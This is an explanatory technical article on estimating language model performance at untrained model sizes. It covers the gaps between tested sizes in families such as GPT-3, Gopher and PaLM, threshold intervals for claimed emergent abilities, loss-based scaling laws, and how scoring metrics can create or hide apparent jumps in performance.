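# Interpolating and extrapolating language model performance when few model sizes have been tested

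## Model families, scaling curves and the sizes that were never trained

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Larger models generally do this better, and researchers use results from models of several sizes to estimate what a model of another size could do. The estimate is an interpolation if the untested size lies between two tested ones, and an extrapolation if it lies beyond the largest. Developers want these estimates before they pay for a training run. Safety researchers want them because some have argued that certain abilities, including harmful ones, appear without warning as models grow. The evidence for that argument comes from very few models. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in eight sizes, DeepMind's Gopher in six and Google's PaLM in three.

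### Scale, loss and task performance

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers count them in millions (M) or billions (B). Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each parameter takes part in about six operations per training token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training procedure works out the correction. This gives a widely used approximation:

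training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Multiplying 6 by the largest GPT-3 model's 175B parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs.

"Scale" can mean parameter count or training compute, and the two don't always rise together. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70B parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280B, yet the two took nearly the same compute because Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens. The parameter count also depends on whether embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) are included. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, counts every trainable parameter when naming its models but leaves out the embeddings when plotting loss against compute.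 The choice matters mostly for small models. In the smallest Gopher model, a table of 32,000 tokens with 512 numbers each has about 16 million entries, more than a third of the model's 44M parameters. In the largest, the embeddings make up about 0.2%.

A language model's cross-entropy loss is its average error in predicting the next token over a long text, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61.

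A downstream task tests an ability, such as doing arithmetic or answering exam questions. Its score means little without the chance level, which is the expected score from random guessing. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, chance is 25%. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the Gopher paper, reports 43.9% for GPT-3 and 60.0% for Gopher. When the model has to write out the answer to a sum, chance is close to zero.

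### Scaling curves and what lies between the points

A model family is a set of models built with nearly the same recipe at different scales. Rae and colleagues trained all six Gopher models on the same mixture of text for the same number of tokens, so that they could attribute differences in performance to size. But they used lower learning rates and larger batches for larger models, and they stored the parameters of the two largest at lower numerical precision.

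Comparisons across families are much harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues name 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, on which PaLM's 62B model beats chance while GPT-3 at 175B and Google's LaMDA at 137B do not, even though the PaLM model is smaller and took less compute to train. Better training data and changes in architecture are the likely reasons, but nobody has run the experiments that would separate their effects. A PaLM model's score therefore cannot simply substitute for the score of a missing size on GPT-3's curve.

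A scaling curve plots performance against scale for one family. The scale axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the step from 1B to 2B is as wide as the step from 100B to 200B. One reason is that a logarithmic axis makes the smaller models easier to tell apart. On a linear axis 17.5 cm long, with the 175B model at the far end, the seven smaller GPT-3 models would all fall within the first 1.3 cm. The other reason is that loss tends to follow a power law, falling by about the same proportion each time scale doubles, and a power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Brown and colleagues found only small departures from such a line. They had 14 points for that graph because they added six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, but they had only eight points for downstream tasks. A scaling law is a formula that researchers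 fit to a scaling curve and use to predict performance at other scales.

GPT-3's largest model is about ten and a half doublings in parameter count above its smallest. The seven smaller models cover the first 6.7 doublings, with neighbours at most one and a half doublings apart. There are no models in the 3.7 doublings between the seventh model and the 175B model. Interpolating means drawing a line across that gap, while extrapolating means continuing the line past 175B, where there is no larger model to guide it.

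The simplest interpolation is a straight line on the logarithmic axis. If a model of size N₁ scores y₁ and the next one up, of size N₂, scores y₂, the estimate for a size N between them is

y = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) × log(N/N₁) / log(N₂/N₁)

On RACE-h, a reading test from Chinese high-school English exams with four options per question, the 7.1B Gopher model scored 30.6% and the 280B model scored 71.6%. The midpoint between the two sizes on a logarithmic axis is the square root of 7.1 × 280, or about 45B, and linear interpolation gives a score of 51% there. Rae and colleagues trained no model near 45B, so this estimate depends entirely on the assumption that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of model size.

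### The sizes behind the early claims

The size gap is the ratio between two neighbouring tested sizes. In the table below, the GPT-3 and Gopher sizes come from the papers that introduced those models, and the PaLM, Chinchilla and LaMDA sizes come from Wei and colleagues. OpenAI at one time let outside researchers query only four GPT-3 models, usually identified as the 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B versions, so their studies had larger size gaps.

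| Family | Tested sizes (parameters) | Widest size gap | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, all models | 125M, 350M, 760M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 175B | 13-fold (13B to 175B) | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| GPT-3, models open to outsiders | 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 175B | 26-fold (6.7B to 175B) | 3.7 and 5.2 |
| Gopher | 44M, 117M, 417M, 1.4B, 7.1B, 280B | 39-fold (7.1B to 280B) | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Chinchilla | 417M, 1.4B, 7.1B, 70B | 10-fold (7.1B to 70B) | 3.4 and 5.1 |
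| PaLM | 8B, 62B, 540B | 8.7-fold (62B to 540B) | 7.8 |
| LaMDA | 2.1M, 17M, 57M, 134M, 262M, 453M, 1.1B, 2.1B, 3.6B, 8.6B, 29B, 69B, 137B | 8-fold (2.1M to 17M) | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| Marin (2025) | 8B, 32B | 4-fold | none |
| Delphi (2026), two largest budgets | 9.7B, 25B | 2.6-fold | smaller budgets have several sizes each |

In most of the older families, the widest gap in size is between the second-largest model and the largest, which drew most of the attention. LaMDA is the exception, with sizes that roughly double at each step from 57M upwards, apart from a 3.4-fold gap between 8.6B and 29B.

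Plotting models by compute instead of parameters can change both the width of the gaps between them and their order. The two largest Chinchilla models differ ten-fold in parameters but, by Wei and colleagues' figures, about 66-fold in compute, because the larger one was also trained on far more text. The 453M LaMDA model took slightly less compute than the 262M one.

The last two rows of the table come from Marin, an open-source project with close ties to Stanford University. Its released models are 8B and 32B, with 8.03 billion parameters (NVIDIA, 2025) and 32.5 billion (LLM Reference, *Marin 32B Base*) respectively. The four-fold gap is modest by the standards of 2021, but these models provide only two points for a scaling curve.

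Delphi is a research ladder, a set of models that Marin trained to study scale. Its compute budgets run from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. At a given budget, the team trained models of several sizes, using fewer tokens for larger models to keep compute constant, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to a Delphi model's place on the ladder. The model described in Marin's card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* has 6.7B parameters and was trained on about one token per parameter. The model in the online demonstration *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)* is less than one and a half times as large but had 33 times the compute. Marin's *About Delphi* gives 25B parameters and 628 billion training tokens for the model at the largest budget.

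Delphi's training budgets are closely spaced mainly at the small end. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a page of follow-up experiments, fits its curves to budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and uses 10²¹ and 10²² only to check the predictions. From 10²¹ upwards the budgets are ten-fold apart, though the team trained several copies at these budgets with different random seeds. It predicted the largest model's loss closely from the small models. Other research collections contain only smaller models. *Gemstones*, by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, released more than 4,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved part-way through training) from models of many shapes, none above 2B parameters.

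### Why sizes are missing

Each point on a scaling curve requires a full training run, and filling the widest gaps takes a lot of compute. A model halfway between GPT-3's 13B and 175B models on a log scale would have about 48B parameters. Training it on the same 300 billion tokens would have taken about 8.6 × 10²² FLOPs, which is more than a quarter of the compute for the 175B model and nearly twice the total for the seven smaller models. Chip time also rises steeply with model size. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that the 8B model trained on 64 chips for 23 days and the 137B model on 1,024 chips for 57.7 days, about forty times as many chip-days.

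Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, but they did not retrain the model because of the cost. A developer who cannot afford to repeat a run to fix a known fault is unlikely to pay for one just to add a point to a scaling curve. Larger runs can also be less stable. When Marin scaled its 8B recipe up to 32B, the team saw many more sudden spikes in the loss than before.

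Developers also tend to publish the sizes that they or their customers will use. Some sizes that seem to be missing may exist but be left out of the main paper on a model. *LaMDA* tabulates training details for only 2B, 8B and 137B, which leaves a 17-fold gap between the two largest, but Wei and colleagues list thirteen sizes under the same name. Developers also don't choose sizes purely to space them evenly. Brown and colleagues wanted to test whether performance changes smoothly with size, but they set each model's exact dimensions by how efficiently it would run across their processors.

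Many of today's leading commercial models pose a more basic difficulty, because their developers do not disclose the models' scale. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges companies to publish each model's training compute, a figure they already have. Outsiders work from indirect evidence. For example, *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, lists xAI's Grok 3 at 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, an estimate based on the training time of a 100,000-chip cluster and the company's remarks about earlier models.

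Parameter counts are no more certain. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post and a weak source, puts Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at one to two trillion parameters. Because GLM-5.2 was openly released, the post can give its size as 753B parameters, of which about 40B are active for any one token. The range from one to two trillion spans a factor of two, which on the logarithmic axis is as wide as many of the gaps between model sizes in the LaMDA family.

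### The 2022 definition of emergent abilities

The best-known claim based on these families is that some abilities are emergent. Wei and colleagues trace their use of the word to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how changes in quantity can produce changes in kind. They define an emergent ability of language models as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", with no limit on how far apart in size those models can be.

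Emergent abilities are said to be sharp and unpredictable. Performance on a scaling curve stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, which Wei and colleagues compare to a phase transition, such as water freezing. The ability in the large model could not have been foreseen by extrapolating from the small ones. Later researchers have disputed both properties. Wei and colleagues also say that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better data or training methods may let a smaller model acquire it.

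Most of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model continues the pattern without further training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models smaller than 13B parameters scored close to zero, as did LaMDA models smaller than about 68B. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance at any size, and PaLM did so only at 540B.

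Wei and colleagues also tabulate the scale at which each ability emerged, which in practice is the scale of the smallest tested model that showed it. The table has nine few-shot entries, excluding a collective entry for BIG-Bench. In seven of them, the ability first appears in the largest model of its family, directly above that family's widest size gap.

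## What two tested sizes reveal about the sizes between them

The meaning of Wei and colleagues' thresholds depends on how models at the untested sizes below them could have performed. Two scores alone are compatible with any score at the sizes between them. Narrowing the possibilities requires assumptions about the scaling curve, and some of these are much easier to defend than others.

Take an invented example that uses PaLM's two smaller sizes. A model with 8B parameters gets 5% of the answers on some task right, and a model with 62B gets 80%. Nobody has trained a 22B model, which would sit almost exactly halfway across the gap on a logarithmic axis. Its possible accuracy depends on the assumption:

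| Assumption | Accuracy at 22B |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Accuracy never falls with scale | 5% to 80% |
| It never falls, and rises by at most 40 points per doubling | 20% to 63% |
| It never falls, and rises by at most 30 points per doubling | 35% to 49% |
| It follows a straight line on the logarithmic axis | 42% |
| It follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve | 31% |
| It jumps in a single step | 5% or 80% |

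### Assuming that performance never falls

If accuracy never falls as models grow, the 22B model must score between 5% and 80%. That is a weak conclusion because the two tested scores are so far apart. If they were 70% and 74%, the same assumption would limit the 22B model's score to a four-point range.

Results from other sizes in the same family, tested on the same task, can support the assumption that scores don't fall as models get larger. Brown and colleagues gave all eight GPT-3 models ten arithmetic tasks with worked examples in the prompt. No score fell by more than 0.6 points from one size to the next larger one. This support is limited because most of the smaller models scored close to zero, so their scores could hardly fall.

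On other tasks the assumption fails badly. CommitmentBank tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a statement. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 57.1% at 2.7B, 33.9% at 6.7B and 55.4% at 13B. Interpolating between the outer two scores would have overestimated the 6.7B model's score by more than 21 points. Some of that dip may be chance, since a second training run of the same size could have scored differently. But on some tasks, scores do fall with size before they rise. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite false answers, larger models did worse in several families, according to Rae and colleagues, while the *TruthfulQA* (2021) paper reports that scores improved again among the largest Gopher models.

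### Limiting how steeply performance can rise

Suppose that accuracy never falls and can rise by at most s points each time the parameter count doubles. For a size N between N₁ and N₂, with scores y₁ and y₂, the limits are then

lowest possible score = the larger of y₁ and y₂ − s × log₂(N₂/N)

highest possible score = the smaller of y₂ and y₁ + s × log₂(N/N₁)

The 22B model is 1.46 doublings above 8B and 1.49 doublings below 62B. With s at 40, it can score at most 5 + 40 × 1.46, or about 63%. It must also score at least 80 − 40 × 1.49, or about 20%, because otherwise the curve could not reach 80% by 62B.

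The limit s is useful only within a narrow range. It cannot be lower than 25.4 points per doubling, the average rise in accuracy in the example, and at exactly 25.4 the straight line is the only possible curve. Above about 51, twice the average, s rules out nothing at 22B that the previous assumption allowed.

Results from closely spaced sizes show how steeply scores can rise with model size. On two-digit addition with one worked example, GPT-3 went from 19.6% at 6.7B to 73.0% at 13B, which is 56 points per doubling. A limit on steepness taken from that result would still allow any score from 5% to 80%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, GPT-3's few-shot score never rose by more than eight points per doubling. A limit measured on one task therefore can't be applied to another.

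There is also a general argument that steps cannot be perfectly sharp. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei discusses the objection that a model with 1,000,000 parameters is unlikely to be guessing while one with 1,000,001 gets 90% right. Wei calls this reasonable in theory but replies that developers don't train such finely spaced sizes. The objection is persuasive, but it doesn't give a value for s. A rise that took a hundredth of a doubling would be consistent with it and would still look like a step on any published scaling curve.

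### Assuming a curve

Estimating a single number for the 22B model requires choosing a curve. On the logarithmic axis, the model is 49% of the way between the two tested sizes, so a straight line gives 5 + 0.49 × 75, or about 42%.

A logistic curve is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. It becomes a straight line when accuracy is expressed as the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy as a fraction. The log-odds are −2.94 at 8B and 1.39 at 62B. The value 49% of the way between them is −0.81, which converts back to an accuracy of 31%.

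Other common curves widen the range of estimates. A straight line on an ordinary scale axis gives 24%, a power law for accuracy gives 20%, and a power law for the error rate gives 56%. All five curves fit both scores exactly because each has two adjustable parameters, so the fit is not evidence for any of them.

Accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%, and the straight line would pass 100% at about 107B, so the line cannot describe the whole scaling curve. It could still be a good description between 8B and 62B. A better way to choose between curves is to hide a measured score and try to estimate it from the others. Outsiders who could query only four GPT-3 models had no scores between 6.7B and 175B, but Brown and colleagues also tested a 13B model, which is a fifth of the way across that gap on the logarithmic axis. The table compares the 13B model's actual few-shot scores with estimates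 from the 6.7B and 175B models.

| Task | 6.7B | 175B | Line at 13B | Logistic at 13B | Actual at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit subtraction | 13.6% | 98.9% | 31% | 36% | 52.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 1.05% | 94.2% | 20% | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| Three-digit addition | 0.9% | 80.4% | 17% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 0.15% | 25.5% | 5.3% | 0.45% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 51.6% | 71.2% | 56% | 56% | 57.5% |
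| HellaSwag | 67.3% | 79.3% | 70% | 70% | 71.3% |

Neither the straight line nor the logistic curve is consistently more accurate. On two-digit subtraction, both estimates are far too low. On the three-digit tasks, the line is too high and the logistic curve too low, while on four-digit addition the logistic curve is almost exactly right. The choice of curve hardly matters for TriviaQA and HellaSwag, where the outer scores are close together and both estimates are within two points of the actual scores. The gap between the two outer scores is therefore a better guide to the likely error than how natural the curve looks.

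### A step or a gradual rise

The 8B and 62B scores do limit how long the rise can take. If accuracy never falls, it climbs from 5% to 80% within the gap, which is 2.95 doublings wide. But they set no minimum. Consider the curve

accuracy = 5 + 75 / (1 + (T/N)^k)

where T is the size at which the rise is half complete and k controls how steep it is. With T at 22B and k at 10, the curve misses the two scores by less than a hundredth of a point, and the middle 80% of its rise takes place between sizes only 1.55-fold apart. Raising k to 100 shrinks that factor to less than 1.05, and the curve fits even better. T could also be 15B or 40B if k is high enough. No scoring error, however small, would help to choose between these curves, because they differ only at sizes that nobody tested.

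Training the 22B model would not establish how gradual the rise is. A score of 5% or 80% would halve the interval that contains the rise. A score of 42% could come from a gradual rise or from a very steep one with its midpoint near 22B. Establishing a minimum width requires at least two sizes with scores partway up, because the rise must be at least as wide as the distance between them.

GPT-3's results on two-digit addition meet that condition. With worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 4.5% at 1.3B, 8.9% at 2.7B, 11.9% at 6.7B, 55.5% at 13B and 100% at 175B. The score rose from 8.9% to 55.5% over a nearly five-fold range of sizes, so this ability did not appear in a single step. For three-digit subtraction, only the 13B model scored clearly above zero but below the 175B model's level. The score rose from 9.2% at 13B to 94.2% at 175B, and because no model was tested within that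 13-fold gap, the rise could have been gradual or sudden.

### Thresholds as intervals

For each ability, the table of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues lists the scale of the first tested model that succeeded. Even if a 20B GPT-3 model could have added four-digit numbers, the entry would still be 175B, because there was no 20B model to test. A threshold interval shows this uncertainty by running from the last size that failed to the first that succeeded. The intervals below use the neighbouring sizes that Wei and colleagues list for each model family.

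| Ability | Family | Published scale | Threshold interval | Width | Scores at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | 13B | 6.7B to 13B | 1.9-fold | 0.9%, 8.4% |
| Four-digit addition | GPT-3 | 175B | 13B to 175B | 13-fold | 0.4%, 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | GPT-3 | 175B | 13B to 175B | 13-fold | 0.05%, 9.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280B | 7.1B to 280B | 39-fold | near chance, more than 20% above chance |
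| MMLU | Gopher | 280B | 7.1B to 280B | 39-fold | about 25% (chance), 60.0% |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70B | 7.1B to 70B | 10-fold | about 25% (chance), well above chance |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540B | 62B to 540B | 8.7-fold | near chance, above chance |

The arithmetic scores, which are Brown and colleagues' few-shot results, show how much a threshold depends on the pass mark. The 13B model counts as the first to manage three-digit addition even though it got more than 90% of the sums wrong. If success means getting half of them right, the interval moves up to 13B to 175B and widens to 13-fold. On two-digit addition, the threshold is between 2.7B and 6.7B for a pass mark of 10%, between 6.7B and 13B for 50%, and between 13B and 175B for 90%.

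The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has between two and 13 options per question, and random guessing would get 22.6%. Guessing gets 50% on Word in Context, where PaLM has modest success. *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) reprints PaLM's scores without worked examples as 47% at 8B parameters and 59.1% at 540B.

When a score is this close to chance, the first success can also be hard to identify. With worked examples, GPT-3 scored 55.0% on Word in Context at 350M and 55.3% at 175B. Wei and colleagues discount this result because the score did not grow with scale and because the 175B model scored at chance (49.4%) on the separate test set. If the result did count as a success, the threshold would be at or below 350M.

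The next smaller model in a family sets the lower end of the threshold interval only if someone tested it on the task. Wei and colleagues also list grounded conceptual mappings, a test in which a model has to relate words such as "north" to positions in a grid written as text. Only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175B parameters, beat chance. The threshold interval is 13B to 175B if the researchers tested all eight GPT-3 models, but it starts at 6.7B if they had access only to the four open to outsiders.

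Intervals also change what we can conclude from comparing thresholds. The published scales for three-digit and four-digit addition differ by a factor of 13, but their intervals meet at 13B, so the true thresholds could be almost equal or differ by as much as a factor of 26. On MMLU, the published scales of 280B for Gopher and 70B for Chinchilla suggest that Chinchilla reached the threshold at a smaller size. That may be right, since Chinchilla trained on far more text, but the intervals overlap from 7.1B to 70B, so these results cannot establish it.

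Models from other families are poor substitutes for the missing sizes. On two-digit subtraction without worked examples, the 20B model in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) scored 68%, ten points more than GPT-3 at 175B. Training more models in the same family is the dependable way to narrow an interval. If accuracy never falls as size increases, each new model at the logarithmic midpoint halves the interval. Three such models would narrow GPT-3's interval for four-digit addition from 3.75 doublings to less than half a doubling.

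### Why loss is safer to interpolate

Loss is much easier to interpolate than accuracy, mainly because it changes so little across a gap. A common formula, which DeepMind introduced with Chinchilla, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited scale. The other four letters stand for constants that determine how quickly loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, use an artificial version for demonstrations, with E at 1.69, A and B at 400, and both exponents at 0.31.

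With PaLM's 780 billion training tokens, this version gives a loss of 2.113 at 8B and 1.953 at 62B. Assuming only that loss never rises with scale, the 22B model's loss must lie between those values, a range of 0.16, or about 8% of the loss. For accuracy, the same kind of assumption left a range of 75 points. The choice of curve also matters little, since a straight line between the two points on the logarithmic axis gives 2.034 at 22B and the formula gives 2.021.

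Researchers also have better evidence for the shape of the loss curve. Wei and colleagues cite work in which loss followed a regular trend over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. This is partly because loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each correct token, so even a slightly better prediction lowers it. On an arithmetic task, a model that raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 10% may still give the wrong answer every time.

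The small error in loss becomes a larger error when converted into model size. In the artificial example, a model with about 19B parameters would reach a loss of 2.034, so an error of less than 1% in loss corresponds to an error of about 15% in size. A good estimate of loss also does not by itself give an estimate of accuracy. In the 8B to 62B example, accuracy could rise from 5% to 80% while loss fell by 8%.

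Loss on the correct answers to one task is a less reliable guide than loss on general text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that this loss improved smoothly with size on arithmetic for models in the GPT-3 family. Wei and colleagues measured it on six BIG-Bench tasks and saw it improve in small LaMDA models whose scores were still near chance. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve bent at the size where the scores rose sharply. Wei cites one of these, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, as a case where the bend is large and hard to predict. If that bend fell between two tested sizes, a straight line drawn from one to the other could give very inaccurate estimates for the sizes between them.

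### How few sizes distort an estimated optimum

Even when loss changes smoothly with model size, testing too few sizes can make estimates of quantities derived from it unreliable. One such quantity is the compute-optimal size, the parameter count that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A model that is too small cannot make full use of its data, while one that is too large uses up the compute before it has trained on enough text. Plotting loss against size for a fixed amount of compute therefore gives a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point is the compute-optimal size.

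von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, did this for models that learn to restore a corrupted text rather than to predict the next token. They corrupted text in five ways, by hiding tokens, by swapping in random ones, or by mixing the two. Their search took 510 training runs but covered only five model sizes, from 25M to 567M parameters without embeddings. Most of the runs varied the batch size, the learning rate and the type of corruption, so a large number of runs did not mean a large number of points on the size axis.

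The simplest estimate of the optimum is the tested size with the lowest loss. With five sizes, that estimate can take only five values. As the compute budget grows, it stays at one size and then jumps to the next, even if the true optimum moves steadily. von Rütte and colleagues report that these raw estimates can deviate significantly from the trend, which they attribute to the small number of unique sizes. They also fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point, which can fall between two tested sizes. These optima followed a power law more closely. For model size, which they measured as compute per token, R² (a measure of fit that equals 1 when the fit is perfect) rose from about 0.95 to 0.99 or more.

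The two methods also gave different scaling laws. For models trained on randomly swapped tokens, the optimal size grew as compute to the power 0.545 with the raw estimates and 0.589 with the parabolas. Extrapolated to 10²² FLOPs, the budget of the largest model in the study, the parabola formula gives an optimal size about 28% larger, but the predicted losses differ by only 0.6%. The curve is almost flat near the bottom of the U, so a model of somewhat the wrong size has only slightly higher loss, and the lowest point is hard to locate.

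Fitting a parabola assumes that the loss curve is symmetric, which is true only if loss falls at the same rate with more parameters as with more data. Czech and colleagues tested the method by fitting parabolas to noiseless losses generated from the published Chinchilla formula. The fits gave the right exponent, but their estimates of the optimum were off by a constant factor at every budget. Sampling a wider range of sizes to capture the whole U makes this error worse. They put the resulting error in the fitted law's intercept at 0.3% when the sizes ran from half to twice the optimum, and at 4.1% when they ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum.

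Estimates from real data can be further off, particularly when most of the tested sizes lie on one side of the optimum. Czech and colleagues extrapolated Meta's published small-scale results for Llama 3 to the compute budget of the 405B model. Fitting parabolas gave an optimum with about 60% more training tokens, and so a much smaller model, than fitting the full loss formula directly. They estimated that using the parabola result would waste 6.5% of the compute. When they removed the budgets with off-centre samples or weakly curved losses, the two methods nearly agreed.

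Fitting the full formula avoids the parabola, but von Rütte and colleagues tried it on their own data and found it unreliable. Czech and colleagues think such problems come mostly from how researchers search for the best-fitting constants. Once the two exponents are fixed, a linear fit gives the other three constants, so the difficult search involves two numbers instead of five.

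## How scoring choices create or hide a jump

A threshold interval is based directly on the tested models' scores, which depend on the models' answers, the rule that turns those answers into a number, and how many questions the test contains. Changing the rule can make a gradual improvement look like a jump, or hide a jump, even though the models stay the same. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported emergent abilities arose in this way.

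Their explanation includes three causes, of which the choice of metric is the best known. A metric can distort steady progress, a test can have too few questions to register the small successes of weak models, and researchers can test too few large models, which is the size gap.

### From steady loss to sudden accuracy

Schaeffer and colleagues start by assuming that a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its parameter count N:

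loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The chance p of producing the correct token is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly with N. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right, a rule known as exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation shows how much the length of the answer matters.

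| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.25 |

The last column approximates token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It falls in proportion to the error rate per token. With 20-token answers, a model that gets 60% of tokens right would look incapable on any ordinary test, while one that gets 95% right would look fairly competent.

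The formula implies that longer answers move the whole scaling curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making the rise steeper, because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as dividing N by a constant. If α is −0.5, going from one token to five moves the curve to sizes 25 times as large. A model family that would have covered the middle of the rise then covers the flat part before it and perhaps the start of the rise.

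The steepness depends only on α, and accuracy can rise by at most about 25 × |α| points per doubling of model size, or 13 points when α is −0.5. GPT-3's few-shot score on two-digit addition rose by 46 points per doubling between 6.7B and 13B, which would require the loss on the answers to fall by about 70% with each doubling. Exact match can therefore explain a long flat stretch more easily than a very steep rise. But Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and a loss curve of another shape could be steeper.

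Multiple-choice tests distort progress differently. The usual rule gives 1 point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a two-option question, if a model's probability for the correct option rises from 49% to 51%, its score jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

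Whether accuracy on a whole test then jumps depends on how similar its questions are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, treats accuracy as the probability that a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. Suppose this score is normally distributed across questions and its mean rises by half a unit per doubling. Accuracy then takes eight doublings to go from 2% to 98% if the standard deviation is one unit, but only two if it is a quarter of a unit.

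The people who assemble a test therefore influence the shape of the curve. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point rise could reflect broad progress in mathematics, or one new skill that let the model solve 60 similar problems.

### The GPT-3 arithmetic experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two worked examples in each prompt. They collected answers from the GPT-3 family and scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance. When the correct result had four or five digits, exact match stayed near zero for the smaller models and then rose sharply with model size. Token edit distance improved steadily as the models grew.

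They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the correct result got longer, as p^L predicts. These results are good evidence that the smaller models had made progress that exact match on a small test missed.

They are much weaker evidence that progress was smooth. The experiments used only the four models open to outsiders, so whichever metric is used, each curve has four points and a 26-fold gap before the last one. The four points could have been the same if token edit distance had improved gradually up to 20B and then abruptly at 30B.

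Brown and colleagues' scores for the 13B model allow a rough check inside that gap. If errors are independent across an answer's L digits, the success rate per digit is the L-th root of exact-match accuracy. The table uses the longest possible answers, three digits for two-digit addition and five for four-digit addition, which flattens the curves as much as possible.

| Size | Two-digit addition, exact match | Implied success per digit | Four-digit addition, exact match | Implied success per digit |
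|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B | 11.9% | 49% | 0.15% | 27% |
| 13B | 55.5% | 82% | 0.4% | 33% |
| 175B | 100% | 100% | 25.5% | 76% |

For four-digit addition, the converted results are what Schaeffer and colleagues would expect: the implied success rate rises by about 6 points per doubling below 13B and 11 above it. This is compatible with gradual improvement, though the 13-fold gap remains. For two-digit addition, the implied rate still rises by 33 points in less than one doubling, so exact match exaggerates the rise but does not create all of it.

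The steepness may also come from scoring the model's most likely answer, as developers often do. The formula p^L instead describes a model that draws each token at random according to its probabilities. When the most likely answer is scored, a digit changes from always wrong to always right as the probability of the correct digit rises from just below that of the most likely wrong digit to just above it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran both kinds of test, and exact match rose sharply in both.

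### BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most other model families with reported emergent abilities, so they analyzed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under any reasonable metric. Using a formula that flags sudden rises, they found possible emergent abilities under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics.

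They then examined Wei's hand-made labels in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks. Emergent abilities appeared under four metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench curves use those two metrics, because 92% would be unremarkable if nearly all of them did.

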